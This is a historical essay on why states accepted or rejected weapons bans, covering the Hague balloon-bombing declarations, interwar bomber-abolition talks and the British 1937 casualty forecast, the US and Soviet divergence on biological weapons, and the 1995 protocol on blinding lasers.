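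Another possible explanation is that Britain had changed its mind about arms agreements in general. It signed none of the three weapons declarations of 1899, but in 1907 it accepted those on gas and expanding bullets as well as the one on bombing. Its prime minister, Sir Henry Campbell-Bannerman, had publicly called for smaller military budgets in 1906. Fear for the fleet would still have made a ban on bombing particularly attractive to Britain.

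Small states also had to judge whom the new weapon would favour. Baron d'Estournelles de Constant, a French delegate to both conferences, argued that aircraft would help them, because skilled and brave airmen could make up for a small army. Théodore Ruyssen, who led a French peace association, replied that aircraft would need factories and special schools costing millions, so the richest states would win in the air as well. Royse reports that nearly all the small states voted for the ban in 1907. Ruyssen's prediction was closer to the truth, since the powers with the most industry built the large bomber fleets in both world wars.

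Of the 44 states, 27 adopted the new declaration. According to lagen.nu's *Hague Declaration (IV,1) prohibiting Projectiles from Balloons*, Britain and the United States were the only great powers that ratified it. It was to last until the close of a third peace conference, which Scott expected in about 1915. That conference never met, so the declaration is still formally in force. It has never applied in a major war, because each one included belligerents that had not joined. In May 1942 the U.S. War Department announced that the declaration "is not binding and will not be observed".

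Crozier's low opinion of the free balloon held up for a long time. From November 1944 Japan released about 9,000 balloons with incendiary and anti-personnel bombs to drift across the Pacific. Most never reached North America, and only one killed anybody, a woman and five Sunday school pupils on an outing in Oregon. British balloons did more harm to Germany, mainly by trailing wires that short-circuited power lines, a use that nobody at The Hague had considered. One attack in 1942 caused over $4 million of damage. More recently Ukraine has sent balloons with satellite navigation and explosives against Russian oil refineries, as the Lieber Institute article describes. These balloons cannot steer, but they can carry attack drones or release a bomb at a chosen position. If they prove effective, the free balloon will have become a useful bomber after more than a century of being nearly useless.

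### A rule about targets, and the first bombs

The states that refused to renew the ban accepted a rule about targets instead. Italy had proposed to forbid bombing only from balloons that could not be steered and had no military crew, which would have banned only the useless version of the weapon. France suggested adding the words "by whatever means" to Article 25 of the regulations on land warfare, which already forbade attacking undefended towns, villages, dwellings or buildings. The conference adopted the addition without dissent.

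The air powers gave up little in the compromise. Generals usually want to bomb a city because it contains troops, guns or something worth defending, and a city with troops and guns in it is hard to call undefended. The U.S. Army held in a 1940 manual, quoted in the Lieber Institute article, that Article 25 largely achieved the main purpose of the 1907 declaration, and that the declaration itself did not restrict attacks by modern military aircraft on armed forces or defended places.

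In April 1911 the Institute of International Law, a private body of jurists, concluded that war from the air was permissible if it put peaceful people in no greater danger than war on land or at sea. On 1 November 1911 an Italian pilot, Giulio Gavotti, carried out the first bombing from an aeroplane, dropping a few small bombs on Ottoman positions in Libya. In March 1912 newspapers reported that an Italian airship had bombed the town of Zanzour, killing four people and wounding ten, all noncombatants.

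*The Use of Balloons in the War Between Italy and Turkey*, an editorial in the American Journal of International Law, treated the report as unconfirmed but used it to examine the law. It concluded that the 1907 declaration did not apply, because Italy had not signed it, and that only Article 25 and the rules protecting hospitals, churches and similar buildings bound both sides. It also expressed doubt that Italy had signed the 1899 ban. The Dutch list shows that Italy ratified that ban, but by 1911 this no longer mattered.

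Hitting a particular building proved much harder than flying to a chosen town, though Crozier had assumed that steering would bring accuracy. As late as August 1941, a British study of bombing photographs found that only about one in three of the aircraft credited with attacking their targets had come within five miles of them. Because bombers could reach cities long before they could hit much smaller targets in them, the city itself became the obvious target.

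### Rules for bombers, 1923 to 1934

All the main belligerents had bombed enemy cities by the end of the First World War. The Washington Conference of 1921–22 appointed a commission of jurists to update the law, which produced the Hague Rules of Air Warfare in 1923. The rules forbade bombing to terrorise civilians, damage non-military private property or injure noncombatants. They allowed attacks on military objectives such as troops, arms factories and transport lines used for military purposes, but not if hitting the objective required bombing civilians indiscriminately.

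No government ratified these rules. In 1928, Royse expected that the danger to civilians would not stop a state from bombing if it thought it could win by breaking the enemy's morale. He was right that states would try this, but he was less cautious about whether it would work. He described air power as able to ignore armies and fleets and "strike directly at the heart of an enemy nation".

By the 1930s many politicians held the same view. In November 1932 Stanley Baldwin, a former and future British prime minister, told the House of Commons that "the bomber will always get through". In June of that year the American president, Herbert Hoover, had proposed to the League of Nations disarmament conference in Geneva that all states abolish their bombers.

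Civil aviation was one of the main obstacles to abolishing bombers. An airliner can carry a heavy load a long way, so a state with a large airline might fit bomb racks to its passenger aircraft and have a bomber force within days of the start of a war. Captain Fisher of the U.S. Navy had made the same point in his 1928 introduction to *Aerial Bombardment*. If all nations sank their warships, he wrote, the one with the most merchant ships would rule the sea, and likewise "the nation having the largest commercial air fleet could take command of the air". Abolishing bombers would have shifted the advantage to the state with the most airliners, and Germany, which the Treaty of Versailles had forbidden an air force, had a large airline.

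France proposed putting civil aviation under international control and giving the heavy bombers to the League. Other states would not go that far. Britain wanted an exception to let it bomb for "police purposes" in outlying regions, such as the North-West Frontier of India. Germany left the conference in October 1933, and the talks ended in 1934 without an agreement.

Governments wanted to abolish the bomber because they thought it was so powerful, but the same belief made abolition look dangerous. If a few hundred bombers could decide a war in weeks, a few hundred converted airliners might too, and no government could safely disarm without controlling every other state's airlines. If governments had expected less of bombing, they could have tolerated some cheating. Converted airliners were also a smaller threat than they seemed. The German Junkers 52 served as both a transport and a bomber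 in the Spanish Civil War, but aircraft designed as bombers soon outclassed it.

### The British casualty forecast

No government estimated the casualties it feared from bombing in more detail than the British. Richard Titmuss describes the method in *Problems of Social Policy* (1950), a volume of the official history of the Second World War. Planners multiplied the weight of bombs they expected by the number of casualties they expected per ton.

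The air staff based its casualty rate on German raids on Britain in the First World War. About 300 tons of bombs had killed about 1,400 people and injured about 3,400, or 16 casualties per ton. But two daylight raids on London in the summer of 1917 had caused about 120 casualties per ton, and the air staff thought that raids on crowded London were the better guide to a future war. It settled on 50 casualties per ton and assumed that a third of the casualties would die.

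The expected weight of bombs depended on what enemy aircraft could carry. It rose from 75 tons a day in 1922 to more than 600 in 1937, while the casualty rate stayed at 50. In 1937 the planners assumed an attack lasting 60 days. With a round 600 tons a day, the calculation is:

- 600 tons × 60 days = 36,000 tons
- 36,000 tons × 50 casualties = 1,800,000 casualties
- one third of 1,800,000 = 600,000 dead

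The government took these figures seriously. In April 1939 the Ministry of Health issued a million burial forms to local authorities. A group of psychiatrists predicted that mental casualties might outnumber physical ones by three to one. Fear of bombing also affected diplomacy. In September 1938, while negotiating with Hitler over Czechoslovakia, Neville Chamberlain told his cabinet that he had flown home over London and asked himself what protection he could offer the thousands of homes below.

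The German air force attacked London almost every night from 7 September to mid-November 1940, a period only slightly longer than the planners had assumed. The two periods are close enough in length to compare the forecast with the result factor by factor. The figures for 1940 are rounded, and the tonnage covers high explosive only.

| Factor | Forecast of 1937 | London, September to November 1940 | Forecast divided by result |
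|---|---|---|---|
| Length of attack | 60 days | 68 days | 0.9 |
| Tons per day | 600 | about 190 | 3 |
| Total tons | 36,000 | about 13,000 | 3 |
| Deaths per ton | 17 | about 1 | 17 |
| Total deaths | 600,000 | about 13,000 | 46 |

The forecast covered the whole country, but adding the few thousand people who died elsewhere in Britain in those weeks would change little. Over the whole war, aircraft dropped some 64,000 tons of bombs on Britain and killed 51,509 civilians, about 0.8 deaths per ton. Adding deaths from the flying bombs and rockets of 1944–45 and from the guns that fired across the Channel brings the total to 60,595, a tenth of what the planners had expected in two months. The predicted wave of mental illness did not occur either.

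The error in tonnage is the smaller of the two and easier to excuse. The planners assumed Germany had a force built to destroy cities, but most German bombers were medium-sized aircraft suited to supporting an army. Germany also had no bases in France or the Low Countries until the summer of 1940, so in 1937 it could not have sustained an attack even on the scale of its later bombing campaign.

Most of the total error came from the estimate of deaths per ton. The two daylight raids of 1917 were a tiny sample, about seven tons of bombs, and hit people who had little warning and little idea of what to do. One bomb hit a school in Poplar and killed 18 children. The planners gave far too much weight to the worst raids on record and applied a rate influenced by them to every ton that would fall on the country, including the many tons that would land in parks, rivers and empty streets.

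Countermeasures also explain part of the gap. Before the bombing began, the government had handed out shelters and moved large numbers of children out of the cities, largely because it believed the forecast, and these measures made the forecast less accurate. But they probably don't explain most of a seventeenfold error. A count in November 1940 found that only about 40 per cent of Londoners were spending the night in any kind of shelter, and the rest were at home or at work.

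Bombing could kill on the scale the British planners feared, although it had not done so in Britain. On the night of 9–10 March 1945 American bombers dropped about 1,700 tons of incendiaries on Tokyo, much of which was built of wood, and killed at least 80,000 people. That is nearly 50 deaths per ton, almost three times the planners' rate. Allied bombing killed at least 350,000 people in Germany, but over five years and with more than a million tons of bombs, or well below one death per ton. The planners were wrong to use a single rate, because deaths per ton varied more than a hundredfold with the buildings, the weather, the type of bomb and the state of the defences.

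Death tolls also do not measure military value. The planners assumed that heavy casualties would break a country's ability or will to fight, and a lower death toll in London does not test that assumption. Germany is a better test, since its cities suffered far more than Britain's and it kept fighting until Allied armies had occupied most of the country. Bombing did reduce Germany's fuel supply, damage its railways, and force it to keep guns and fighter aircraft at home. These effects helped the Allies, but they took years and enormous fleets of bombers to achieve, while the forecasts of the 1930s were for a quick decision.

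## Why did Washington and Moscow judge biological weapons so differently?

The British planners who overestimated bombing in 1937 learned of their error within a few years. Governments never got such a test for biological weapons, which use bacteria, viruses or other living organisms to make people, animals or crops ill. The United States renounced them in 1969, after its officials concluded they had little military use. The Soviet Union signed a treaty against them in 1972 and then secretly built the largest biological weapons programme in history.

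### A clause added in 1925

The Geneva Protocol was mainly about gas. Its ban on "bacteriological methods of warfare" came from a Polish proposal, and the delegates who accepted it had almost no evidence of what such methods could do. Historians have traced attempts by German agents in the First World War to infect horses and mules meant for the Allied armies, contrary to Watts, who knows of no documented use in that war. These attempts had no visible effect on the fighting.

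Watts attributes the clause to revulsion and quotes a League of Nations committee that called germ warfare "particularly odious". The committee reported in 1932, so its words are poor evidence of what delegates thought in 1925. Price's explanation of the 1899 gas ban, that states easily renounce a weapon nobody has, fits at least as well. The clause also imposed little on states. It did not define bacteriological methods, and like the ban on gas, it left states free to stockpile weapons.

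The ban may even have encouraged interest in biological weapons. Ishii Shiro, the army doctor who built up Japan's programme in the 1930s, reportedly reasoned that diplomats would not have banned a useless weapon. His units spread plague and other diseases in China. Watts cites an estimate of as many as 500,000 Chinese casualties, but nobody can reliably separate the deliberate outbreaks from the epidemics that war causes. Thousands of Japanese soldiers reportedly fell ill in 1942 after advancing into an area their own side had contaminated.

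American investigators questioned Ishii and his colleagues after the war, and the United States shielded them from prosecution in return for their data. A Soviet court tried twelve other Japanese servicemen in 1949. Yet *US Policy on Chemical and Biological Warfare and Agents* (1969), the Interdepartmental Political-Military Group's main report for the American review, told the National Security Council in its introduction that there had been no known use of biological agents in modern times, overlooking Japan's use of them, the only large wartime case.

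### The American review of 1969

President Nixon's secretary of defense, Melvin Laird, asked for the review in April 1969. He expected public criticism of the chemical and biological programmes to grow, according to *The Nixon Administration's Decision to End U.S. Biological Warfare Programs* (Wampler, 2001), a collection of declassified documents. American forces were using tear gas and herbicides in Vietnam, and thousands of sheep had died in Utah in 1968 after a nerve agent trial.

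In May, Henry Kissinger, the national security adviser, ordered a study from the State and Defense Departments, the CIA, the president's science adviser and the arms control agency. Nixon later called it the first such review in over 15 years (*Statement on Chemical and Biological Defense Policies and Programs*, Public Papers of the Presidents, 1969). The Defense Department was slow to contribute, and Kissinger had to extend the deadline, according to document summaries in the State Department's *Chemical and Biological Warfare; Geneva Protocol; Biological Weapons Convention*.

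A panel of the president's science advisers recommended that the United States renounce offensive biological warfare and destroy its stocks. Lee DuBridge, the science adviser, endorsed the recommendation and sent it to Kissinger in October. Matthew Meselson, a Harvard biologist and former colleague of Kissinger's, also sent him studies arguing that the weapons carried high risks and had limited use.

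The American programme was small, costing about $36 million a year when the country's military spending was about $80 billion. The government had once been more enthusiastic about these weapons. In 1959, President Eisenhower's government issued guidance that the United States would be ready to use chemical and biological weapons whenever they would make its forces more effective.

On 30 October Kissinger chaired a White House meeting of senior officials. The National Security Council's minutes, *NSC Review Group Meeting* (1969), record their arguments about four issues.

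Infected people take time to fall ill, so a biological attack cannot immediately stop an advancing enemy. Vincent McRae, from the science adviser's office, thought the armed forces would rarely choose biological weapons, given this delay and the uncertainty about how people would respond to infection.

**Reliability.** In a summary for the meeting, the National Security Council staff called the agents hard to control and their effects hard to predict. Rear Admiral Frank Vannoy, representing the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the heads of the armed services, suggested that the weapon might work well in an attack on an island, where American forces could give the defenders a fever lasting a week or more. He conceded that some children, old people and sick people would die. McRae replied that there was little data on how well the weapon would work even there.

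Kissinger pointed out that a government would need time to notice a biological attack and deliver a counterattack, which would itself take time to work. Retaliation in kind would therefore come too late to affect the battle.

Ronald Spiers of the State Department could imagine striking first with biological weapons in some circumstances, but he thought the United States would also be using nuclear weapons by then. Kissinger asked why anyone would need both. Vannoy said it depended on how much destruction one wanted. He then argued, more persuasively, that if a strict treaty limited nuclear weapons, the United States might face a strong Soviet biological force with nothing to match it. Such a treaty would have made biological weapons more valuable by limiting the best alternative to them.

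The evidence was weakest on the Soviet Union. Edward Proctor of the CIA said that the agency had no information on Soviet plans. It knew of Soviet exercises with chemical weapons but none with biological ones. Henry Loomis of the United States Information Agency said that the best use of biological weapons would be secret and did not seem to require field exercises, so their absence meant little. Kissinger said a Czech chemist had told him of a major effort under way, but he did not know whether the man meant chemical or biological weapons.

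The staff summary gave the president four options: keep a full capability, keep only agents that disable people temporarily, keep only research for both attack and defence, or keep only research for defence. Every agency except the Joint Chiefs supported the last option. The staff judged that lethal biological weapons had "no clearly defined military utility" and that keeping a full capability would do unacceptable political damage.

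Nixon announced his decision on 25 November. The formal order, the National Security Council's *National Security Decision Memorandum 35* (1969), renounced all methods of biological warfare, including those meant only to disable. It limited the programme to defensive research, but let scientists study offensive uses as far as planning defences required. The order kept chemical weapons for deterrence and retaliation, although Wampler writes that Nixon ended the offensive chemical programme as well. In February 1970 Nixon extended the renunciation to toxins, the poisons that living organisms produce.

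### Two explanations of the American decision

One explanation is that Washington gave up a weapon it thought had little tactical use. The staff summary, McRae's remarks and Wampler's description of Meselson's studies all support this directly. Vannoy told the meeting that the United States had no militarily significant quantity of lethal biological agents, and a government that prized the weapon would surely have made more.

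The other explanation is that the United States renounced biological weapons because they could work and were cheap. In field trials in the 1960s, the Defense Department released live agents at sea in the Pacific, with caged monkeys as subjects, and the results suggested that a biological attack could infect a very large area. Meselson has argued in later years that a nuclear power had nothing to gain from showing poorer states how to kill on a similar scale.

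Parts of the record also support this. The Interdepartmental Political-Military Group wrote that a small amount of an agent could infect hundreds of square miles, and that a state with limited modern industry could acquire crude weapons at no great expense. At the October meeting, Loomis mentioned American experiments suggesting that the weapons would be extremely effective in certain buildings, and Vannoy said that they would be highly effective against civilians. Kissinger asked whether countries could acquire biological weapons before nuclear ones, and everyone agreed that they could.

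But nobody at that meeting said that the United States should therefore set an example, and the staff summary does not give this as a reason either. The documents show that officials believed the argument's premises, but they are weaker evidence that the decision was based on it.

The two explanations conflict less than they seem to, because they concern different uses and different owners. A slow weapon is nearly worthless against troops who are already attacking, but it may still kill a great many people in a city. The United States could already destroy cities faster and more predictably with nuclear weapons, so biological weapons added little to its strength. A state without nuclear weapons might gain much more from biological ones. An official could therefore believe that biological weapons worked, that his country did not need them, and that their spread would be dangerous.

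The trials also proved less than their supporters tend to claim. They were good evidence that an agent could infect animals over a wide area, but they could not show how well soldiers would fight while falling ill or how an enemy with nuclear weapons would respond. After most of the large trials were over, McRae said that there was little data on effectiveness, so either he did not know the results or he did not think they showed how useful the weapons would be in war.

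Mauroni (2014), in *U.S. Chemical and Biological Warfare Policy*, disagrees with the low estimate, arguing that chemical and biological weapons strengthened outnumbered American forces and provided a buffer between conventional and nuclear war. This is plausible for chemical weapons, which act quickly, but less so for biological ones. A president looking for a step short of nuclear war would have to wait days to learn whether a biological attack had worked, and by then the war might have gone nuclear.

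The better-documented explanation is that biological weapons had little military value to the United States and keeping them was politically damaging. The United States probably also wanted to discourage other states from pursuing them.

### A treaty that nobody could check

Britain had already proposed a treaty on biological weapons alone. The Soviet Union insisted that any treaty cover chemical weapons too, but dropped this demand in 1971. Both superpowers signed the Biological Weapons Convention in April 1972. It forbids states to develop, produce or stockpile biological agents and toxins except in types and quantities that peaceful purposes justify. Watts notes that it does not mention use directly, although the parties later confirmed that it rules out use.

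The convention has no inspectors. A state that suspects another of cheating can complain to the United Nations Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto.

American officials understood this weakness. Vannoy told the October meeting that without on-site inspections the United States had "zero capability" to determine whether a rival could produce the weapons, and Proctor agreed. William Cargo of the State Department answered that verification mattered less if the United States was going to limit itself to research anyway. Richard Pedersen, also of the State Department, added that after giving up the weapons on its own, Washington could support a treaty for whatever it got in return.

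In 1969 most American officials expected so little of biological weapons that they could accept a ban they had no way to verify. In the bomber talks of the 1930s, by contrast, fear of cheating had helped to block a ban. The American reasoning was sound if biological weapons really were of little use to anyone with nuclear weapons. But without verification, a government that thought more highly of biological weapons could sign the treaty and keep working on them at little risk.

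### The Soviet programme

Most of the detail about the Soviet programme comes from two scientists who left it. Vladimir Pasechnik, who directed an institute in Leningrad, defected to Britain in 1989. Ken Alibek, the deputy head of the programme's supposedly civilian branch, moved to the United States in 1992. Neither had sat with the leaders who made the main decisions, and many of the relevant Soviet records remain closed.

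The Soviet armed forces had worked on biological weapons since the 1920s, and they expanded the work greatly in the early 1970s, at about the time Moscow signed the Biological Weapons Convention. Soviet biology had fallen far behind because the state had long suppressed genetics in favour of the theories of Trofim Lysenko. Yuri Ovchinnikov, a leading biochemist, reportedly persuaded the Soviet leader, Leonid Brezhnev, and his military advisers that the new molecular biology would produce better weapons. The government then set up Biopreparat, ostensibly to make drugs and vaccines. The whole programme eventually employed tens of thousands of people.

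Ovchinnikov had an interest in the advice he gave, because weapons money could rebuild his science. Attention from the top made biological weapons a priority in Moscow. Kissinger had worried about a similar effect at the October meeting, where he said that attention from senior officials sometimes raised a programme's priority. He considered the low priority of American biological work "a form of tacit arms control".

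Soviet leaders also seem to have doubted that the United States had really ended its biological weapons program. Wampler gives several reasons for suspicion. J. H. Rothschild, a retired American general, claimed in 1964 that infecting Soviet territory with brucellosis could stop an invasion of Western Europe. Nixon's order left room for research on offensive uses. In 1975, a Senate committee revealed that the CIA had kept a small stock of agents and toxins in violation of the ban.

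The CIA stock cannot explain the original expansion, because Moscow had begun it before the Senate hearings, but the stock may have confirmed what officials there already thought. American intelligence may also have added to the suspicion. Raymond Garthoff, a former American diplomat, wrote in 2000 that double agents had fed Moscow false reports of a secret American biological programme. Nobody has shown how much weight Soviet leaders gave to these reports.

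Soviet suspicion of a hidden American programme was probably sincere at lower levels. Alibek, by his own account, believed in it until December 1991, when he toured former weapons sites in the United States and found that they had long since turned to other work. Among Soviet leaders, the suspicion may have been partly an excuse. A government worried mainly about American cheating would have had good reason to demand inspections, but inspectors would also have found the Soviet laboratories.

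In 1969, American analysts guessed that Moscow was unlikely to open a strategic attack with biological weapons but might use them later in a general war. Alibek described plans of roughly this kind, with some agents reserved for total war against the United States and others for targets well behind the front. The Soviet view of how the weapons would work was therefore fairly similar to Vannoy's, but Washington and Moscow disagreed about how much to spend on a weapon with that use.

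Relative advantage may explain part of the difference. Once the United States had destroyed its stocks, the Soviet Union had a weapon that its rival lacked and could hardly defend against. The Interdepartmental Political-Military Group had reported in 1969 that the United States had no system for detecting a biological attack and no prospect of one. But the United States could still reply with nuclear weapons, so the advantage mattered only if Moscow could hide its responsibility or if a nuclear war had already begun.

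The way each government took advice probably explains more of the difference. In Washington, a science adviser's assistant could contradict an admiral in front of Kissinger, and a professor with no stake in the programme could send Kissinger papers. The Soviet programme was so secret that few people outside it knew enough to object, and those inside depended on it for money and careers.

### What came out in and after 1992

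The first strong sign of the Soviet programme was an accident in April 1979, when anthrax escaped from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk, a city in the Urals, and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat. American intelligence suspected the laboratory, but Meselson, among others, found the Soviet explanation plausible for years. He later led the team that matched the victims' locations to a plume of anthrax from the laboratory and published the finding in 1994.

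In 1992 the Russian president, Boris Yeltsin, acknowledged that the programme had continued in breach of the convention and ordered it to stop. Russia then agreed with Britain and the United States to exchange visits to suspect sites. The visits ended in the mid-1990s, and Russia never opened its main military laboratories to foreign inspectors. Russian officials have since gone back to denying much of what Yeltsin admitted.

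### Can anyone show that either state was wrong?

The clear errors are mostly about the rival. National Security Council staff wrote in 1969 that no nation was known to regard biological warfare as important to its security. The wording was careful, but it made a lack of information sound reassuring, and within a few years the statement was badly out of date. Soviet officials who believed that the American weapons programme had continued in secret were also wrong.

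The value of the weapon itself is harder to judge. As a deterrent, the Soviet programme looks like a poor investment. Mauroni writes that a credible deterrent required a state to demonstrate its ability to use the weapons, but Moscow hid its ability. Western suspicion after Sverdlovsk might have had a slight deterrent effect, but Soviet diplomats spent a decade trying to dispel that suspicion.

Whether biological weapons would have helped to win a war is unknown, because the superpowers never fought the general war that would have tested them. The strict nuclear treaty that worried Vannoy never came about, so the United States kept the nuclear alternative that had made biological weapons seem unnecessary. Nothing since then has contradicted the American estimate, but this is weak support because the estimate was never tested.

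The claim that biological weapons would help weaker states has had one partial test. Before the Gulf War of 1991, Iraq, which had no nuclear weapons, filled bombs and missile warheads with biological agents. The American-led coalition suspected this and vaccinated some of its troops, but it attacked anyway. Iraq did not use the weapons, perhaps because three members of the coalition had nuclear ones. Iraq had kept its cheap biological arsenal hidden, however, and a state that openly threatened to use one might have had more success in preventing an attack.

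## Were blinding lasers banned because they were of little use?

The ban on blinding lasers seems to have held, unlike the ban on biological weapons, which the Soviet Union signed and secretly broke. In October 1995 a conference in Vienna prohibited laser weapons designed to blind people permanently. No army had fielded them in significant numbers, and a senior American official said he knew of no military requirement for blinding. If he was right, governments gave up almost nothing by agreeing to the ban, as Royse's rule would predict. But other evidence from 1995 suggests that armies did want these lasers, and because of the ban, no one has found out how useful they would have been.

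### From science fiction to a draft treaty

Sweden pursued a ban for more than twenty years. It first proposed one in 1973, according to *Vienna meeting sets ban on blinding laser weapons* (Arkin, 1995). The Campaign to Stop Killer Robots (2014) reports that Sweden raised the subject again during the first negotiations on the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty to which states can add protocols on particular weapons. Little information was available in the 1970s, and some government experts thought lasers for use against people were unlikely to appear soon.

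In 1986 Sweden and Switzerland asked an international Red Cross conference to pass a resolution declaring the use of lasers to blind people illegal because it caused unnecessary suffering. Doswald-Beck, who took part in the talks as a Red Cross lawyer, reports in *New Protocol on Blinding Laser Weapons* (1996) that a few states interested in the weapons opposed the resolution, while most of the others had not heard of the research and took it for science fiction.

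The Red Cross then held four meetings of experts between 1989 and 1991 to establish whether anyone was likely to make such weapons and what they would do to people. At one meeting, the experts compared blindness with other war wounds, because opponents of a ban argued that it was better to be blinded than killed. Peters (1996), in *Blinding Laser Weapons*, weakens this argument by reporting that conventional weapons such as rifles kill only about a quarter of their casualties, and that about half of all wounded soldiers return to duty within fifty days. A laser might therefore often blind someone permanently who would otherwise have recovered from a conventional wound. At the last meeting, the experts disagreed about whether existing law already prohibited blinding, but the vast majority wanted a new treaty rule.

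In 1993 France requested a conference to review the 1980 convention. The conference was meant to tighten the rules on landmines, and Sweden had to press hard even to get lasers discussed. By January 1995, 25 countries supported a protocol, and only the United States opposed having one at all. Its delegate, Michael Matheson, said that the difficulties for legitimate military lasers outweighed "any arguable humanitarian benefits".

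### What armies expected of the weapon

Armies began using lasers to measure distances in the 1960s, and later used them to guide bombs and missiles. From the mid-1970s, American companies also developed lasers to disable an enemy's sights and sensors, and these could also blind people. The eye focuses visible and near-infrared light on the retina, its light-sensitive layer, concentrating a laser beam about 100,000 times. The beam burns the retina or bursts blood vessels there, and no treatment can reverse the damage.

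The table shows some of the systems known by late 1995. Most of the details come from *Blinding Laser Weapons* (1995), a report by Human Rights Watch, which was campaigning for the ban.

| System | Intended use | Status by autumn 1995 |
|---|---|---|
| Laser Countermeasure System (United States), mounted on a rifle | Disabling sights and sensors; could burn a retina at 3,000 feet | Production contract signed in August |
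| ZM-87 (China), on a tripod | Injuring eyes at 2 to 3 km and dazzling at up to 10 km | On sale |
| Stingray (United States), on an armoured vehicle | Disabling sights and sensors | Prototypes sent to the Gulf War, not used |
| Dazer (United States), hand-held | Disabling sights and sensors | Sent to the Gulf War, not used |
| Laser Dazzle Sight (Britain), on warships | Dazzling attacking pilots | Reportedly used in the Falklands War, since withdrawn |

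Supporters had good reasons to expect a lot from these lasers. American military studies of the early 1980s called them "highly effective force multipliers", according to Peters. A beam travels at the speed of light and makes no sound, so a soldier cannot dodge it. Countermeasures also looked weak. Goggles can block one known wavelength, but an attacker can build a laser that fires several or switches between them. In 1988 the U.S. Air Force had little better to offer its crews than advice to shield their eyes with their hands or close one eye. Medical experts estimated in 1990 that between a quarter and a half of soldiers in battle without eye protection would suffer damage that reduced their vision.

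Most objections to blinding lasers were practical. A laser needs a clear line of sight, and smoke or dust weakens the beam. The gunner can't easily tell whether he has hit anyone, or by how much he missed. Long-range guided weapons could already destroy many of the same targets. The ZM-87 weighed nearly 73 pounds with its tripod, and the American rifle-mounted laser did badly in early field tests because it was too heavy. Human Rights Watch concluded from interviews with people in the American programmes that the weapons were of very limited military use.

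An organisation campaigning for a ban had a motive to conclude that blinding lasers were of little use, but some of its evidence came from supporters of the weapons. Brigadier General Jack Nix, who supported laser weapons at the U.S. Army Infantry School, admitted in 1994 that the country had spent hundreds of millions of dollars and fielded only two Stingrays, which the Army had since taken apart. In July 1995 the Army still had not worked out tactics for using the lasers. This slow progress shows that the weapons were immature, but it is weaker evidence that a working version would have been useless.

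### The American reversal

In May 1995 Human Rights Watch (1995) published details of ten American laser weapon programmes, many of them previously unknown to the public. The report and the press coverage led the Defense Department to review its policy. On 31 July, 51 members of Congress asked Defense Secretary William Perry to ban the deliberate use of lasers to blind people.

Commanders had doubts too. American forces brought experimental lasers when they covered the withdrawal of United Nations troops from Somalia early that year, but Lieutenant General Anthony Zinni forbade his troops to dazzle people with them. According to Arkin, Marines used one of the lasers to light up the chest of a man in a hostile crowd, which frightened people away.

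On 31 August the Army signed a contract worth $16.8 million for the first 50 rifle-mounted lasers and 25 training versions, part of a plan to buy about 2,500. The next day Perry announced that the United States would not use lasers "specifically designed to cause permanent blindness of unenhanced vision" and would support negotiations to ban them. On 5 October, while the delegates in Vienna were finishing the text, the Pentagon cancelled the rifle-mounted laser.

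Jan Lodal, the deputy undersecretary of defense for policy, said that blinding made many people uncomfortable and that there were "no ascertainable military requirements" for it. This is the best direct evidence that Washington saw little value in the weapon, but Lodal was right only in the sense that no programme had blinding as its official purpose. The Marine Corps had a formally approved requirement for a laser to counter enemy optics, and ranked it fourteenth among 29 kinds of equipment it needed for close combat. Such a laser could also blind people, and the Army had just ordered one that could.

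### What the protocol prohibits

The conference adopted the Protocol on Blinding Laser Weapons on 13 October 1995. It had dealt mainly with landmines, but those talks broke down. Arkin calls the laser protocol the meeting's only success.

Article 1 prohibits using or transferring laser weapons designed to blind permanently, even if blinding is only one of their combat functions. The United States had proposed the words "specifically designed", and the French delegation took "specifically" to mean "exclusively". On that reading, a weapon built both to destroy sensors and to blind would have been legal. The Red Cross persuaded the delegates to state in the article that the ban covers such weapons too.

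The article protects only "unenhanced vision", meaning the naked eye or an eye behind glasses or contact lenses. Article 2 requires states to take all feasible precautions against causing permanent blindness with other lasers, for instance by training their troops. Article 3 exempts blindness that is an incidental effect of legitimate laser use, including use against optical equipment. The protocol therefore allows range-finders and target designators. It also allows dazzlers, which are meant to blind only temporarily.

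Britain and the United States insisted on these limits because they feared that a soldier who accidentally blinded someone with a range-finder might face a war crimes charge. Britain said that without them it would have to restrict its range-finders and accept less accurate weapons. Germany replied that soldiers were more likely to be victims of blinding than to be accused of it.

Campaigners objected strongly to the exemption for optical equipment, which negotiators added only in the last informal talks. A laser beam aimed at binoculars burns the user's eye without damaging the binoculars. Doswald-Beck argues that nobody could reasonably call this injury incidental. The European Parliament nevertheless regarded the exemption as a loophole.

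The protocol does not ban production. Ten states wanted a production ban, but four objected that it would require inspections and that there was no time to negotiate them. Article 4 defines blindness by a standard measure of how sharply a person sees, but lasers destroy patches of the retina and can leave a hole in the field of view that this measure doesn't record. Some delegations wanted the definition to include a precise number so that they could recognise a violation, and one added that its weapons designers needed a number too.

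### Why governments agreed

The United States opposed any protocol in January 1995 but had changed its position by September, although the lasers were about as useful as before. This suggests that low military value was not the main reason for the ban. Between those months, the public had learned about the American programmes, and a Chinese company had begun selling the ZM-87 at an arms fair in the Philippines.

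The Chinese sale affected the United States' advantage over its rivals, because American troops depended heavily on binoculars, sights and laser designators. The Marine Corps warned that enemies with adjustable lasers could "deny us use of our optical devices". The Pentagon also believed that Iran, Iraq, Libya, North Korea and Syria were interested in turning commercial lasers into weapons against eyes and sensors. Perry's spokesman said in October that the United States hoped to stop the spread of "a new and dangerous weapon". A government that thought blinding lasers were useless would have had little reason to worry about who bought them. Washington probably judged, as it had with biological weapons, that it needed the weapon less than its weaker rivals did.

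Moral revulsion helps explain why governments singled out blinding. In 1994 the Red Cross circulated a brochure entitled *Blinding Weapons: Gas 1918...Lasers 1990s?*, with a picture of soldiers blinded by gas on its cover. The French delegation in Vienna called deliberate blinding a perversion. Perry found that few senior officers thought blinding either useful or appropriate. But when Sweden made much the same moral case in 1986, governments were indifferent because they did not believe the weapon was coming. Governments found the argument more persuasive once companies had lasers ready to sell.

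Concern for other military lasers explains the wording of the protocol and why the United States and Britain could accept it. Matheson had objected in January to the effect on legitimate lasers, and the final text largely removed that objection. That concern doesn't explain why Washington cancelled the rifle-mounted laser. An Army legal memorandum of 1994 had concluded that even a ban on weapons designed solely to blind would not affect this system, since its main target was optical equipment. The Pentagon could probably have defended the laser under the protocol but gave it up anyway. A source quoted in Military & Aerospace Electronics' *Optical warfare* blamed its cancellation on the public stigma of laser weapons. Its weight and its price of $85,000 or more per unit must have made the decision easier.

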